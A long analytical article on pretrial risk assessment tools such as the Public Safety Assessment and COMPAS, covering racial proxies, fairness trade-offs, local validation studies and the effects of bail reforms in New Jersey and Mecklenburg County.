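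- The scores are calibrated, so black and white defendants with the same score fail equally often.
- Errors fall equally, so among defendants who wouldn't fail, the share with a high score is the same for every race.

A reader can check the claims about inputs from the list of items alone, but needs records of what people did after release to check calibration and errors. Neither tool uses race, so their designs differ mainly in their use of proxies for it.

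### What the PSA leaves out

The PSA has no item for employment, education, housing, neighbourhood, family, drug use, mental health or sex. A 2021 presentation by San Luis Obispo County's probation department listed unemployment and homelessness as facts the tool doesn't use. Juvenile records don't count either, according to *PSA Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018), from Utah's courts. Northpointe's PRRS-II, by contrast, includes employment, length of residence and drug abuse, and even the CAPA keeps drug abuse.

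Critics can overstate the contrast by counting every item on the COMPAS questionnaire. A 2018 journal article described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. The company, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these measure a person's needs and don't affect the risk score.

DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2020) describe their study, *Public safety assessment: Predictive utility and differential prediction by race in Kentucky*, as the first validation of the PSA. In their longer 2018 working paper, they write that the PSA leaves out these social and economic facts to reduce bias against poor people and communities of colour. The developers' stated reason was that facts from interviews didn't improve the predictions.

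Leaving out these facts answers the law professor Sonja Starr's objection that items such as employment and education are rough measures of poverty and race, so a defendant can get a worse score for being poor. Two defendants with identical records get the same PSA scores even if one has just lost a job, but they may get different PRRS-II scores.

The PSA uses one demographic fact, age. The criminologist Michael Tonry opposes counting youth against people at sentencing, because young people's minds are still developing and they are less to blame. That objection is weaker before trial, when a court isn't supposed to be punishing anyone. But the PSA adds 2 points for defendants aged 22 or younger, and in Kentucky they had new arrests no more often than older defendants. Age may still help predict new arrests among people with similar records, because young people have had less time to build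 up a record.

### Is a criminal record a proxy for race?

The rest of the formula comes from a person's dealings with police and courts: pending charges, convictions, missed hearings, jail sentences and whether the current charge is violent. The Kentucky researchers write in their working paper that the PSA doesn't use arrests or charges, but their own list of its factors includes a pending charge. A pending charge adds 3 points to the new-arrest score, more than any other answer.

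Bernard Harcourt, a legal scholar, argues that a criminal record is a proxy for race, because police have long enforced the law more heavily against people of colour. Suppose two 30-year-olds, Carl and Dan, both carry a small amount of drugs most weekends. Carl lives where police often stop and search people, and he gets a misdemeanour conviction with a 14-day jail sentence, and later a pending charge. Police have never searched Dan. If police now arrest both men for the same minor offence, Carl gets 6 new-arrest points and a score of 4, while Dan gets no points and a score of 1. In the PSA's development data, 30 per cent of people with Carl's score had a new arrest, compared with 10 per cent of those with Dan's.

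The prediction may even come true, because if police keep searching Carl more often than Dan, Carl is more likely to be arrested again. A researcher who compares scores with arrests will then conclude that the formula worked. A study that measures new crime by counting arrests can't rule this out.

Minor offences probably make the problem worse, because police have more choice about whom to stop for them. *PSA Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* counts even a traffic conviction if the offence could have brought a jail sentence. Old convictions never lose their points, so past policing keeps affecting scores for as long as the convictions stay on record.

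There are still good reasons to use the record. It concerns what people did in earlier cases, whereas losing a job is not an offence. Requiring a conviction excludes the many arrests that don't lead to one. In a review of pretrial research cited in the working paper, prior convictions and missed hearings were among the strongest predictors, though all the correlations were weak. Judges will look at the record whether or not they have a tool. Without its items on past and pending cases, the PSA would have only age and the current charge, which would make it little better than a bail schedule.

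Some critics, such as Starr, treat criminal history as a legitimate factor at sentencing despite unequal enforcement. The PSA's design therefore addresses much of her objection but little of Harcourt's.

Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, one of the PSA's developers, studied a federal risk tool for people already convicted. They found that black people had higher scores mainly because they had longer records. They found little evidence that the same score meant different things for black and white people, but warned that some uses of the tool could still affect black people more. The Kentucky researchers point out that such data can't show whether the longer records came from heavier policing or from more offending.

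### The dispute over Broward County

The 2016 dispute over COMPAS was about how to measure errors. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and looked up their later criminal records. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people scored before trial. The reporters counted a recidivism score of 5 or more out of 10, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as "higher risk".

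| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New offence within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new offence | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new offence | 28% | 48% |
| New offence, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the errors in the middle two rows. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more, the false positive rates fell to 16 and 5 per cent, but the ratio between them grew.

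The reporters also tested whether criminal history explained the difference in scores. Among people of the same age and sex, with the same number of past offences and the same later offending, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher-risk score. Other COMPAS items that track race could explain this gap. But the reporters only counted past offences, so differences in how serious or recent those offences were could also explain part of it.

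Northpointe rejected the findings in a letter that ProPublica quoted in its story. The company based its case on the last row of the table, which shows that higher-risk ratings were right about equally often for both races, so a judge could read a rating the same way whatever the defendant's race. In a separate reply, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed the data and found that a given score meant much the same for black and white defendants.

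ProPublica's data also had a flaw that affects Northpointe's measure more than ProPublica's. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the dataset included too many people who had reoffended, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36 to 45 per cent. This makes higher-risk ratings look right more often than they were. It hardly changes the false positive rates, because those cover only people who didn't reoffend.

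The dispute provides little evidence about how well COMPAS works before trial. ProPublica didn't analyse the failure-to-appear score, and it followed people for two years, while a case usually lasts less than nine months.

### Why both standards can't hold

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) showed that better data wouldn't have settled the argument. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose scores correspond to the same chance of reoffending in each group can't also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across the groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently reached a similar result at about the same time.

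An invented example like the earlier one, but with 1,000 released people in each group and both kinds of error, shows why:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 500 | 125 |
| Arrested, among those rated high | 300 (60%) | 75 (60%) |
| Rated low | 500 | 875 |
| Arrested, among those rated low | 100 (20%) | 175 (20%) |
| Arrested in total | 400 (40%) | 250 (25%) |
| Rated high, among those not arrested | 200 of 600 (33%) | 50 of 750 (7%) |
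| Rated low, among those arrested | 100 of 400 (25%) | 175 of 250 (70%) |

The ratings mean the same in both groups, but group A's false positive rate is five times group B's.

Suppose a court tries to fix this by lowering group A's false positive rate to 7 per cent. It can't tell which of the 500 high-rated people will be arrested, so it picks 400 of them at random and changes their rating to low. That leaves 100 people rated high. Of these, 40 aren't arrested, which is 7 per cent of the 600 people in group A who aren't arrested. But group A now has 900 people rated low, and police arrest 340 of them, or 38 per cent. In group B, police still arrest 20 per cent of the people rated low, so a judge would have to know a defendant's group to interpret a low rating.

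Chouldechova's proof uses one equation, which holds for any group and any tool that rates people high or low:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the group's base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-rated people who fail. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who fail despite a low rating. For group A, the equation gives a false positive rate of 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 33 per cent. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only *p* can differ on the right side of the equation. Groups with different base rates must then have different false positive rates, unless the tool never wrongly rates anyone high.

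Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, reach the same conclusion about a wider set of fairness measures. Except in trivial cases, no tool can satisfy all of them, and making a tool fairer by one measure generally reduces its accuracy.

The harm from unequal false positives, like the harm from wrong violence flags, depends on what the court does with the rating. Chouldechova shows that, among people who don't reoffend, the average extra penalty for one group equals the penalty attached to a high rating times the gap in false positive rates. If a higher-risk rating in Broward had added $1,000 to everyone's bail, black defendants who didn't reoffend would have faced about $220 more on average than white defendants who didn't. If a high rating had led only to a free ride to court, the same black defendants would have received more help on average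 instead. The equation holds whichever tool a court uses, but the court can reduce the harm by attaching lighter conditions to high scores.

Balancing two groups' overall rates could still leave unequal rates among people with similar records. In the Broward data, Chouldechova found that the racial gap in false positives persisted among people charged with misdemeanours who had few past offences.

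All of this applies to other risk tools too. APPR notes that validation studies evaluate how accurately the PSA estimates outcomes across race and gender, but a tool can pass such a test and still have false positive rates that differ greatly from group to group.

### The Kentucky test

The Kentucky study covers 164,597 cases in which a defendant booked between July 2013 and December 2014 was released before trial. The defendant was white in 133,517 of them and black in 27,656. The researchers weren't fully independent of the PSA's developers, who had already processed the data and coded the risk factors.

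The researchers used a method that psychologists developed to check whether a college entrance test predicts grades equally well for black and white students. It estimates how the failure rate rises with the score for each race. If one race fails more often at every score, the scores understate that race's risk. If the failure rate rises more steeply for one race, each step up the scale means a larger increase in risk for that race, and researchers say that race "moderates" the score. Because such a large sample makes even trivial differences statistically significant, the researchers counted only differences that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 times.

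| Score | Missed court: black | Missed court: white | New arrest: black | New arrest: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 6.7% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 9.3% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 13.8% | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 26.5% | 18.7% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 31.0% | 32.4% | 25.7% | 26.5% |

Black defendants with the lowest failure-to-appear score missed court far more often than white defendants with the same score, but the two groups' rates were similar at scores of 3 and above. The score was also less accurate at ranking black defendants by risk, with an AUC of 0.612, compared with 0.655 for white defendants.

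The researchers wrote in the working paper that this suggested "serious shortcomings" in the failure-to-appear model, but concluded in the abstract of the published article that the differences "do not lead to disparate impact". The milder conclusion has some basis, because the error made low-scoring black defendants look safer than they were, which would tend to help them get released. But that doesn't show whether the PSA's false positives fall equally across racial groups.

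This mismatch also shows a drawback of leaving a trait out. A formula that included race could correct the lowest scores, but only by giving black and white defendants with the same record different scores. ProPublica found a similar mismatch between men and women in Broward County. Among people COMPAS rated high-risk, 61 per cent of men reoffended within two years but only 48 per cent of women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county didn't use it.

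The new-arrest score did better. It ranked black and white defendants about equally well (AUCs of 0.659 and 0.647), and race didn't change how strongly the score predicted new arrests. White defendants had 14 per cent higher odds of a new arrest than black defendants with the same score, so the score slightly overstated black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'.

For violence, the error was in the opposite direction. Black defendants were arrested for violent offences nearly twice as often as white defendants (1.8 against 1.0 per cent), and more often at the same violence score. Among people one point short of a flag, the rates were 2.9 per cent for Black defendants and 2.0 per cent for white defendants. These numbers are small, and the researchers found no evidence that race moderated the score.

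The study doesn't include false positive rates, but readers can calculate them from the counts in the working paper. If a new-arrest score of 4 or more counts as high, about 39 per cent of black defendants with no new arrest had a high score, compared with 26 per cent of white defendants. Among those who had a new arrest, 36 per cent of black defendants and 54 per cent of white defendants had scored 3 or less. With a cut-off of 5, the false positive rates are about 14 per cent for black defendants and 9 per cent for white defendants.

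So the PSA has the same pattern of errors that ProPublica found in COMPAS. The figures can't show which tool is fairer, because the places, outcomes, follow-up periods and cut-offs all differ.

Chouldechova's result explains less of the gap in Kentucky than in Broward, because the base rates in Kentucky were almost equal. About 11.1 per cent of black defendants and 10.7 per cent of white defendants were rearrested. Yet about 41 per cent of black defendants scored 4 or more, compared with 28 per cent of white defendants. If black defendants with high and low scores had been rearrested at the same rates as white defendants with those scores, the gap in false positive rates would have been about 5 percentage points instead of 13.

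Most of the gap therefore comes from a small calibration error. Among people who scored 3 or less, about 6.8 per cent of black defendants were arrested again, compared with 8.0 per cent of white defendants. Black defendants had received more points than their later arrests justified, which would follow from Harcourt's argument if their records partly reflect heavier policing. Other explanations are possible. For example, the data cover only released people, and judges may have been more selective about which black defendants they released.

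### Six groups in three counties

A comparison by race alone can hide problems that affect, say, black women but not black men. DeMichele, Silver and colleagues, in *Testing Predictive Biases at the Intersection of Race-Ethnicity and Sex*, therefore compared white, black and Hispanic men and women. They used records of 26,336 people booked and released in 2017 and 2018 by three counties in two states. None of the counties used the PSA at the time, so the scores, which the researchers calculated afterwards, couldn't have influenced who was released.

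They compared AUCs between groups 42 times and found one significant difference, in a county where the failure-to-appear score had an AUC of 0.603 for black men and 0.685 for white women. They also tested whether a step up each scale meant the same for every group. The one exception was in the same county, where the new-arrest score separated low-risk from high-risk defendants less well among black men than among white men. Black men with low scores had more new arrests than expected from their scores, and those with high scores had fewer.

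DeMichele and colleagues read these results as support for the PSA because the groups with the highest average scores usually also had the highest failure rates, which suggests to them that the scores may reflect real differences in behaviour. But the problem of Carl and Dan applies to new arrests, since heavier policing would raise both a group's scores and its arrest rate.

The lack of significant differences is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers used the same strict threshold as in Kentucky, but with about a sixth as many people, split between three counties and up to six groups. A study that small could easily miss a moderate difference. Only one county recorded Hispanic ethnicity, so the results for Hispanic defendants come from that county. The researchers didn't report false positive rates.

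### Pennington County, South Dakota

Neither study looked at Native Americans, who make up about 10 per cent of the population of Pennington County, South Dakota, and about half of the people in its jail. The county started using the PSA in 2018, partly to reduce that disparity. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) tested the PSA on 4,570 closed cases in which the court released the defendant on their own recognizance between June 2018 and December 2021. The defendant was Native American in 2,876 of the cases and white in 1,454.

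For white defendants, the failure-to-appear score worked about as well as in Kentucky, with an AUC of 0.64. For Native American defendants the AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than a coin toss. This table shows how often people with each score made it to court:

| Failure-to-appear score | Native American | White |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.3% | 84.2% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 69.6% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 67.3% |
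| 5 | 55.2% | 62.4% |
| 6 | 59.7% | 53.3% |

Native American defendants with the best possible score were the least likely of any group in the table to appear in court. A judge who relied on the score would have expected them to need the least help. The average score was higher for Native American defendants, at 4.1 against 3.1, so many of them faced the prospect of stricter conditions because of a score that was almost uninformative.

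The new-arrest score performed better. Its AUC was 0.61 for Native American defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in how arrest rates rose with the score.

Part of the failure-to-appear result may come from the way the county keeps records. Staff record only the first thing that goes wrong in a case, so if police rearrest a defendant who then misses court, the missed hearing never enters the data. People with high failure-to-appear scores tend to have high new-arrest scores too, so this rule probably hides more missed hearings among them than among low scorers. But the same rule applied to white defendants, whose scores still predicted missed hearings. The rule also can't easily explain why more than half of the roughly 200 Native American defendants with a score of 1 missed court.

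The study's account of overall success is also unreliable. Zottola and colleagues write that about two-thirds of people appeared in court and had no new arrest. But by their own figures, 37 per cent missed court and another 37 per cent were arrested again. Since nobody could be recorded as having done both, only about a quarter of people had neither outcome. The data also lacked release dates, so the researchers couldn't account for how long each person had been on release. Part of the study period fell during the pandemic, when courts and police may have recorded missed court dates and arrests differently.

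Even so, the results are bad enough to justify the researchers' advice that the county stop using the failure-to-appear score to set release conditions and use it, if at all, only to offer voluntary help. Other places have had milder versions of the problem. Zottola and colleagues list eight earlier tests, and in five of them the relationship between the failure-to-appear score and missed court dates differed by race. The relationship between the new-arrest score and its outcome differed by race in three tests, and the violence score showed no such difference in any.

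They also suggest adding an assessment of facts that can change, such as the interview-based PRINS from King County. They cite a research review in which such tools predicted better for Indigenous people than tools based on fixed facts. But PRINS relies partly on facts that the PSA leaves out to avoid bias. The county would therefore need to test whether the interview answers improve predictions for Native American defendants or mainly add points for being poor.

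## How accurately each tool predicts

Zottola and colleagues tested Pennington County's failure-to-appear score on local cases and found that it was almost useless for Native American defendants. In this kind of test, called a validation study, researchers take people whom a court released, find or calculate each person's score, and search the records for missed hearings and new arrests up to the end of the case. They call the tool valid if people with higher scores missed hearings or were arrested more often.

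*Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* (Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen, 2020) points out that a county may be no better off with a valid tool, because judges may ignore the scores or use them badly. A validation result can also go out of date as policing and court schedules change, so California requires each county to repeat the test every three years. Skog and Lacoe studied San Francisco because of this requirement.

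### Who is missing from the data

People who get out of jail before trial usually differ from those who don't. In San Francisco, 3,530 of the 13,411 people studied stayed in jail until their cases ended. Their new-arrest scores averaged 4.1, compared with 3.2 for people who got out, and 31 per cent had a violence flag, compared with 12 per cent of those who got out.

An invented example shows how detention decisions can affect an AUC. Suppose 100 people have high scores and 100 have low scores. If everyone were released, police would rearrest 50 of the high scorers and 10 of the low scorers. But the judges also read the police reports, and they detain 60 high scorers, including 40 of the 50 whom police would have rearrested.

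| | If everyone went home | Among people released |
|---|---|---|
| New arrests, high score | 50 of 100 | 10 of 40 |
| New arrests, low score | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The formula hasn't changed, but it looks much less accurate because the judges were good at identifying dangerous defendants. Release conditions can also make it look less accurate. If text reminders get high scorers to their hearings, the researchers count those defendants as wrongly rated risky.

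The size of the distortion depends on whom judges detain, which varies from place to place. According to APPR, nearly 40 per cent of the people detained in Fulton County, Georgia, had failure-to-appear scores of only 1 or 2. Greiner and colleagues know of no established statistical method that solves the problem, so they analysed only released people, as earlier researchers had.

### Three local tests of the PSA

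McLean County is a mostly white county in central Illinois with about 170,000 people. Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque, uses the PSA only for felony cases. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) tested the tool there on six years of cases.

| | McLean County | Bernalillo County | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
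| Period | Jan 2016 – Jan 2020 | July 2017 – June 2023 | May 2016 – Dec 2019 |
| Cases with a release | 6,345 | 22,387 | 9,881 |
| Missed court | 18% | 25% | 49% |
| New arrest | 16% | 19% | 55% |
| New violent arrest | 5.5% | 4.8% | 18% |
| AUC, failure to appear | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| AUC, new arrest | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| AUC, violence flag | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

All three studies use similar labels for AUCs. Those from 0.55 to 0.63 are "fair", those from 0.64 to about 0.70 are "good" or "moderate", and higher ones are "strong" or "excellent". Every AUC in the table is at least "fair" by this standard, but the labels are generous. With an AUC of 0.63, if one person in a pair had the predicted outcome and the other did not, the score ranks them in the wrong order 37% of the time, counting a tie as half a mistake.

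A judge can learn more from the failure rates at each score. The next table gives them for Bernalillo County, calculated from Severson and Ferguson's counts, and for San Francisco.

| Score | Missed court: Bernalillo | Missed court: San Francisco | New arrest: Bernalillo | New arrest: San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 34% | 8% | 33% |
| 2 | 16% | 44% | 12% | 49% |
| 3 | 24% | 51% | 19% | 55% |
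| 4 | 30% | 60% | 23% | 62% |
| 5 | 38% | 69% | 30% | 68% |
| 6 | 45% | 66% | 30% | 74% |

In McLean County, the share of defendants who missed court rose from 9 per cent at a score of 1 to 52 per cent at a score of 6. The share arrested again rose from 4 to 30 per cent, or about 5 percentage points for each one-point increase in score.

Within each place, the PSA sorts people in roughly the right order, but the same score can correspond to very different levels of risk in different places. People with the lowest new-arrest score in San Francisco had new arrests more often than people with the highest score in Bernalillo County. The two AUCs for new arrests, 0.62 and 0.64, don't show this difference because an AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A San Francisco judge who relied on the national development data would expect one in ten people with a score of 1 to have a new arrest,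 but the local figure was one in three.

Some adjacent scores also correspond to similar outcomes. In Bernalillo County, people with new-arrest scores of 5 and 6 were arrested at almost the same rate. In McLean County, Greiner and colleagues couldn't confirm a difference in missed court dates between scores of 1 and 2, or between 5 and 6. In San Francisco, the rate of missed court dates fell slightly at the top score, but this may be chance because only 330 people had that score. Local data may not support a release conditions matrix that sets different conditions for a 5 and a 6.

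Severson and Ferguson also looked at how serious the new offences were, and found that about 40 per cent were misdemeanours or petty misdemeanours. Among people with the highest new-arrest score (6), 30 per cent were arrested again and 18 per cent were arrested for a new felony. Fewer than 3 per cent were arrested for a new felony in the three most serious of New Mexico's four degrees.

### Do all nine facts earn their points?

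In both Bernalillo County and San Francisco, people aged 22 or younger, who get 2 extra points on the new-arrest score, had new arrests about as often as everyone else. But when Skog and Lacoe compared people in San Francisco who were alike on the other six facts in the score, young people had about 47 per cent higher odds of a new arrest, so the extra points seem justified, at least in that city.

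The evidence for giving points for age is weaker in Bernalillo County. Severson and Ferguson tested how much worse a statistical model predicted when they removed each fact in turn, and age was among the least useful. They suggest changing the weight given to age for local use, which APPR's rules don't allow.

The PSA may be able to ignore very old convictions with little loss of accuracy. A 2023 study by DeMichele and colleagues, which APPR summarises, counted only convictions and sentences from recent years, with cut-offs between one and ten years. The new-arrest score predicted as well as it did with the full record, and a smaller share of black people were scored as high risk. The study used data from one large jurisdiction, so other places would need to repeat it.

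In McLean County, whether a person had missed a hearing in the past two years was more closely correlated with missing court than the full failure-to-appear score was. In Bernalillo County, the full score had a slightly stronger correlation.

### How often the violence flag was right

Because violent arrests are rare, most flags should be wrong, and in all four places most of them were. The Harris County figures come from APPR's summary of a study of more than 60,000 cases from 2017 to 2019.

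| Place | Violent arrest, with flag | Violent arrest, without flag |
|---|---|---|
| McLean County | 13% | 4% |
| Bernalillo County | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| San Francisco | 36% | 16% |
| Harris County, Texas | 10.2% | 3.6% |

People flagged for violence were arrested for violent offences at two to four times the usual rate, but most of the people who had a violent arrest had not been flagged. The share flagged was about 31 per cent in Bernalillo County and less than a quarter in San Francisco.

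San Francisco's high rates partly reflect its broad list of violent offences. Even there, nearly two-thirds of flagged people had no violent arrest.

An AUC for the PSA's violence prediction can describe either the underlying points or the yes-or-no flag based on them. Judges see the flag but not the points. Skog and Lacoe's main figure of 0.66 is for the points, and their AUC for the flag is 0.57. In Bernalillo County, the AUC falls from 0.62 for the points to 0.57 for the flag. Courts lose some accuracy by showing only a yes or no, though a more detailed scale might also alarm judges more.

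### Why the results differ so much

San Francisco is unusual in that researchers have validated the PSA there twice. In 2016 Christopher Lowenkamp, one of the tool's developers, tested it on 15,876 of the city's cases from 2010 to 2013. He found that 7 per cent of people with a new-arrest score of 1 were arrested again, whereas Skog and Lacoe later found 33 per cent. The AUC for new arrests was 0.69 in his study and 0.62 in theirs.

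The higher reoffending rates in Skog and Lacoe's study probably reflect more complete records, not a several-fold rise in reoffending among San Franciscans. Lowenkamp used only local records, so his scores left out convictions in other counties and his failure counts left out arrests there. Skog and Lacoe used the scores that staff had produced from state criminal histories, and counted arrests anywhere in California. About two-thirds of the people in Lowenkamp's study had new-arrest scores of 1 or 2, compared with a third in Skog and Lacoe's.

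The study with the poorer data had the higher AUC, possibly because people who live outside the city tend to have both short records and few new arrests there. The score would then seem to predict their good behaviour when it was reflecting where they lived. McLean County's results may have a similar problem, because Greiner and colleagues couldn't get statewide arrest data in time.

Time on release also matters, because someone who is out longer has more hearings to miss and more time in which police might arrest them. People in San Francisco typically spent 144 days in the community before their cases ended, compared with 50 days in Bernalillo County.

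Courts can also change the failure rate even if defendants' behaviour doesn't change. In March 2022, New Mexico's supreme court ordered regular status hearings for defendants who were out of jail. Bernalillo County had held 21 such hearings from 2017 to 2021, and held 2,492 in the next two years. The share of people missing court was 20 per cent before the pandemic, 30 per cent during it and 34 per cent afterwards. Severson and Ferguson think the extra hearings were probably the main cause. The new-arrest rate didn't change significantly.

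Because places differ so much, AUCs for the same formula vary widely. For failure to appear, Skog and Lacoe list figures from 0.60 in Harris County to 0.73 in Los Angeles. For new arrests, the AUC was 0.61 in Pierce County, Washington, according to APPR, and 0.72 in Los Angeles. Results can differ even when researchers study the same place again. In Lucas County, Ohio, researchers tried to reproduce the results of a 2016 report on the PSA and could not.

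APPR argues that results across the validation studies are consistent enough for courts to have confidence in the tool. That is a fair claim about how the tool ranks people, because higher scores usually go with more failures, although Pennington County is a serious exception. But the failure rate at a given score varies across the studies, so a court can learn its own rates only from its own data.

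Much of this evidence is also getting old. The McLean County cases end before the pandemic and before Illinois abolished cash bail, so judges there now release a different mix of people. New Mexico's courts have since commissioned the *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*, dated December 2025, which extends the testing beyond Bernalillo County. The most recent local test is Lovins and Magnuson's *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County*.

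### COMPAS and the PSA on the same people

To compare how well two tools predict, researchers need to score the same people with both and check for the same outcome. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) came closest to doing this. Arnold Ventures, which pays for the PSA, was one of the paper's funders.

Wang and colleagues started with ProPublica's data on 11,757 people in Broward County who had COMPAS scores, and could calculate PSA scores for 1,954 of them. They then checked who faced any new charge within six months, roughly the length of a pretrial period, and within two years. They used fixed periods because the length of a case depends on the court as well as the defendant.

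They compared the PSA's new-arrest score with COMPAS's General Recidivism Risk score. They also built several models and tested each on cases held back from training. The table shows the AUCs.

| Tested in Broward County | New charge within six months | New charge within two years |
|---|---|---|
| PSA new-arrest score | 0.577 | 0.605 |
| COMPAS general recidivism score | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Wang and colleagues' short points table | 0.585 | 0.624 |
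| Best of their models | 0.625 | 0.670 |

COMPAS had a slightly higher AUC than the PSA, correctly ranking about three more pairs in every 100. When Wang and colleagues split the sample into five parts, each tool's AUC varied between the parts by nearly as much as this difference.

The PSA may also have been at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues reconstructed its scores from Broward County's public records, so the scores probably left out convictions elsewhere, which court staff are supposed to look up. The COMPAS scores were the ones the county had produced. COMPAS's general score was designed to predict new offences over two years, whereas the PSA was designed for the period before trial. But the difference in time periods can't be the whole explanation, because COMPAS was ahead at six months too.

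The PSA's AUC for violence was 0.675 at six months and 0.649 at two years. The results table has no AUC for COMPAS's violence score, so the comparison covers only new charges in general.

Their short points table for two-year outcomes in Broward County makes both tools look rather elaborate. It gives one point each for being 31 or younger, having at least four earlier misdemeanour charges, and having been charged with something in the past three years. A formula then converts the total to a probability:

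Chance of a new charge = 1/(1 + e^(2 − points))

No points means a 12 per cent chance, one point 27 per cent, two points 50 per cent and three points 73 per cent. The table uses three yes-or-no questions, and its AUC came within 0.01 of COMPAS's.

Wang and colleagues ran a second test on 250,778 people in Kentucky, where they had PSA scores but no COMPAS scores. This time they counted only new charges that led to a conviction. The PSA's AUC was 0.718 at six months and 0.711 at two years, while their best model's was 0.785 and 0.759. A points table based only on the number of earlier arrests that led to conviction had an AUC of 0.708 at two years, almost the same as the PSA's.

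### Should each place have its own formula?

Wang and colleagues conclude that courts should use models built from local data and update them regularly. They built models with data from Kentucky and from Broward County, then tested each set in the other place. In predicting new charges within two years, the Kentucky models had AUCs about 0.04 to 0.06 lower in Broward County than models built there, and the Broward County models had AUCs about 0.05 to 0.12 lower in Kentucky than local models.

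Age seems to be one reason. In Broward County, people under 30 were the most likely to have a new charge, and nearly all the short points tables for that county included age. In Kentucky, the risk of a new conviction peaked in the early to mid-thirties, and the general two-year table did not include age.

This is good evidence against using a formula in a new place without checking it. It is weaker evidence against the PSA, because the PSA's developers pooled data from 283 jurisdictions to avoid depending on one. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from the change of outcome, since the models were trained to predict charges in one place and convictions in the other.

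The Kentucky results are harder for the PSA's defenders to dismiss, because the best local model beat the PSA by 0.05 to 0.07 in a state that had supplied much of the data used to develop it. The value of a local model depends partly on how many cases it can learn from. Kentucky has hundreds of thousands, but a small rural county could end up with a formula that mostly fits chance patterns. Wang and colleagues suggest that states build the models instead, or that researchers use a small amount of local data to adjust a more general one.

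### What these figures can rank

Wang and colleagues found that COMPAS's general score was slightly better than the PSA's new-arrest score at ranking people in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 by their chance of a new charge. They didn't test the PRRS-II, so the result doesn't extend to Northpointe's pretrial tools. They also didn't test how well COMPAS or the PSA predicts missed court dates, one of the two main things a pretrial tool is meant to predict.

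Comparing AUCs from separate studies is not a reliable way to rank the tools, because the ranking can change with the cities chosen. The CAPA's AUC for new arrests in San Diego was 0.70, which is higher than the PSA's 0.62 in San Francisco but lower than its 0.72 in Los Angeles. The PRRS-II's AUC of 0.67 in Kent County is also hard to compare, because it covers missed court dates and new felony arrests together.

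In Wang and colleagues' results, the PSA's AUC at two years was 0.106 higher in Kentucky than in Broward County, while COMPAS and the PSA differed by only 0.026 on the same people in Broward County. The change of place, records and outcome made about four times as much difference as the change of tool. However, Wang and colleagues warn readers not to compare a model's results across the two datasets.

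A fair test of the PSA against the CAPA would be relatively easy because both tools use only records. San Diego could calculate PSA scores for people it has already assessed with the CAPA, then count missed hearings and new arrests separately for each tool. Testing the PRRS-II would be harder because the county would also need to know each person's job and length of residence at the time of arrest.

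## What happens when judges are given the scores

APPR also claims that the PSA can raise release rates without increasing missed court dates or crime. Testing this requires comparing cases in which judges had the scores with similar cases in which they didn't. Some of the best-known evidence comes from places that adopted the PSA alongside other reforms, but two randomized trials, in Wisconsin and Utah, come much closer to isolating the effect of the scores.

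### New Jersey and Mecklenburg County

On 1 January 2017, New Jersey replaced a system that relied heavily on money bail with one based on risk, which it measured with the PSA. MDRC, a research organisation, studied the results in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019). The PSA's funder, Arnold Ventures, also paid for this evaluation. Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains* reports that the number of people who spent ten or more days in jail fell by a third.

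Arrests fell too, by 12.5 per cent, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ bail reform showing early signs of success, report finds*. Judges see PSA scores only after an arrest, so showing them the scores can't directly explain that drop. Something else in the reform or in policing was changing at the same time.

Other parts of New Jersey's reform could also explain the shorter jail stays. Arnold Ventures' own account says a state committee had recommended a risk tool along with monitoring for released defendants, speedy-trial laws, and a constitutional amendment letting judges detain dangerous people without bail. Speedy-trial deadlines and ending money bail can both shorten jail stays even if no judge ever looks at a score. New Jersey is good evidence that a state can cut long jail stays with the PSA as part of its system, but it doesn't show what would happen in a state that adopted only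 the PSA.

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, made a smaller set of changes. It adopted the PSA in June 2014 and trained court staff, magistrates and judges in release standards and the use of risk scores. Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019) evaluated the changes for MDRC, using the cases of more than 60,000 people. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* summarises the findings as less money bail, more release on recognizance, and no increase in missed court dates or new crime.

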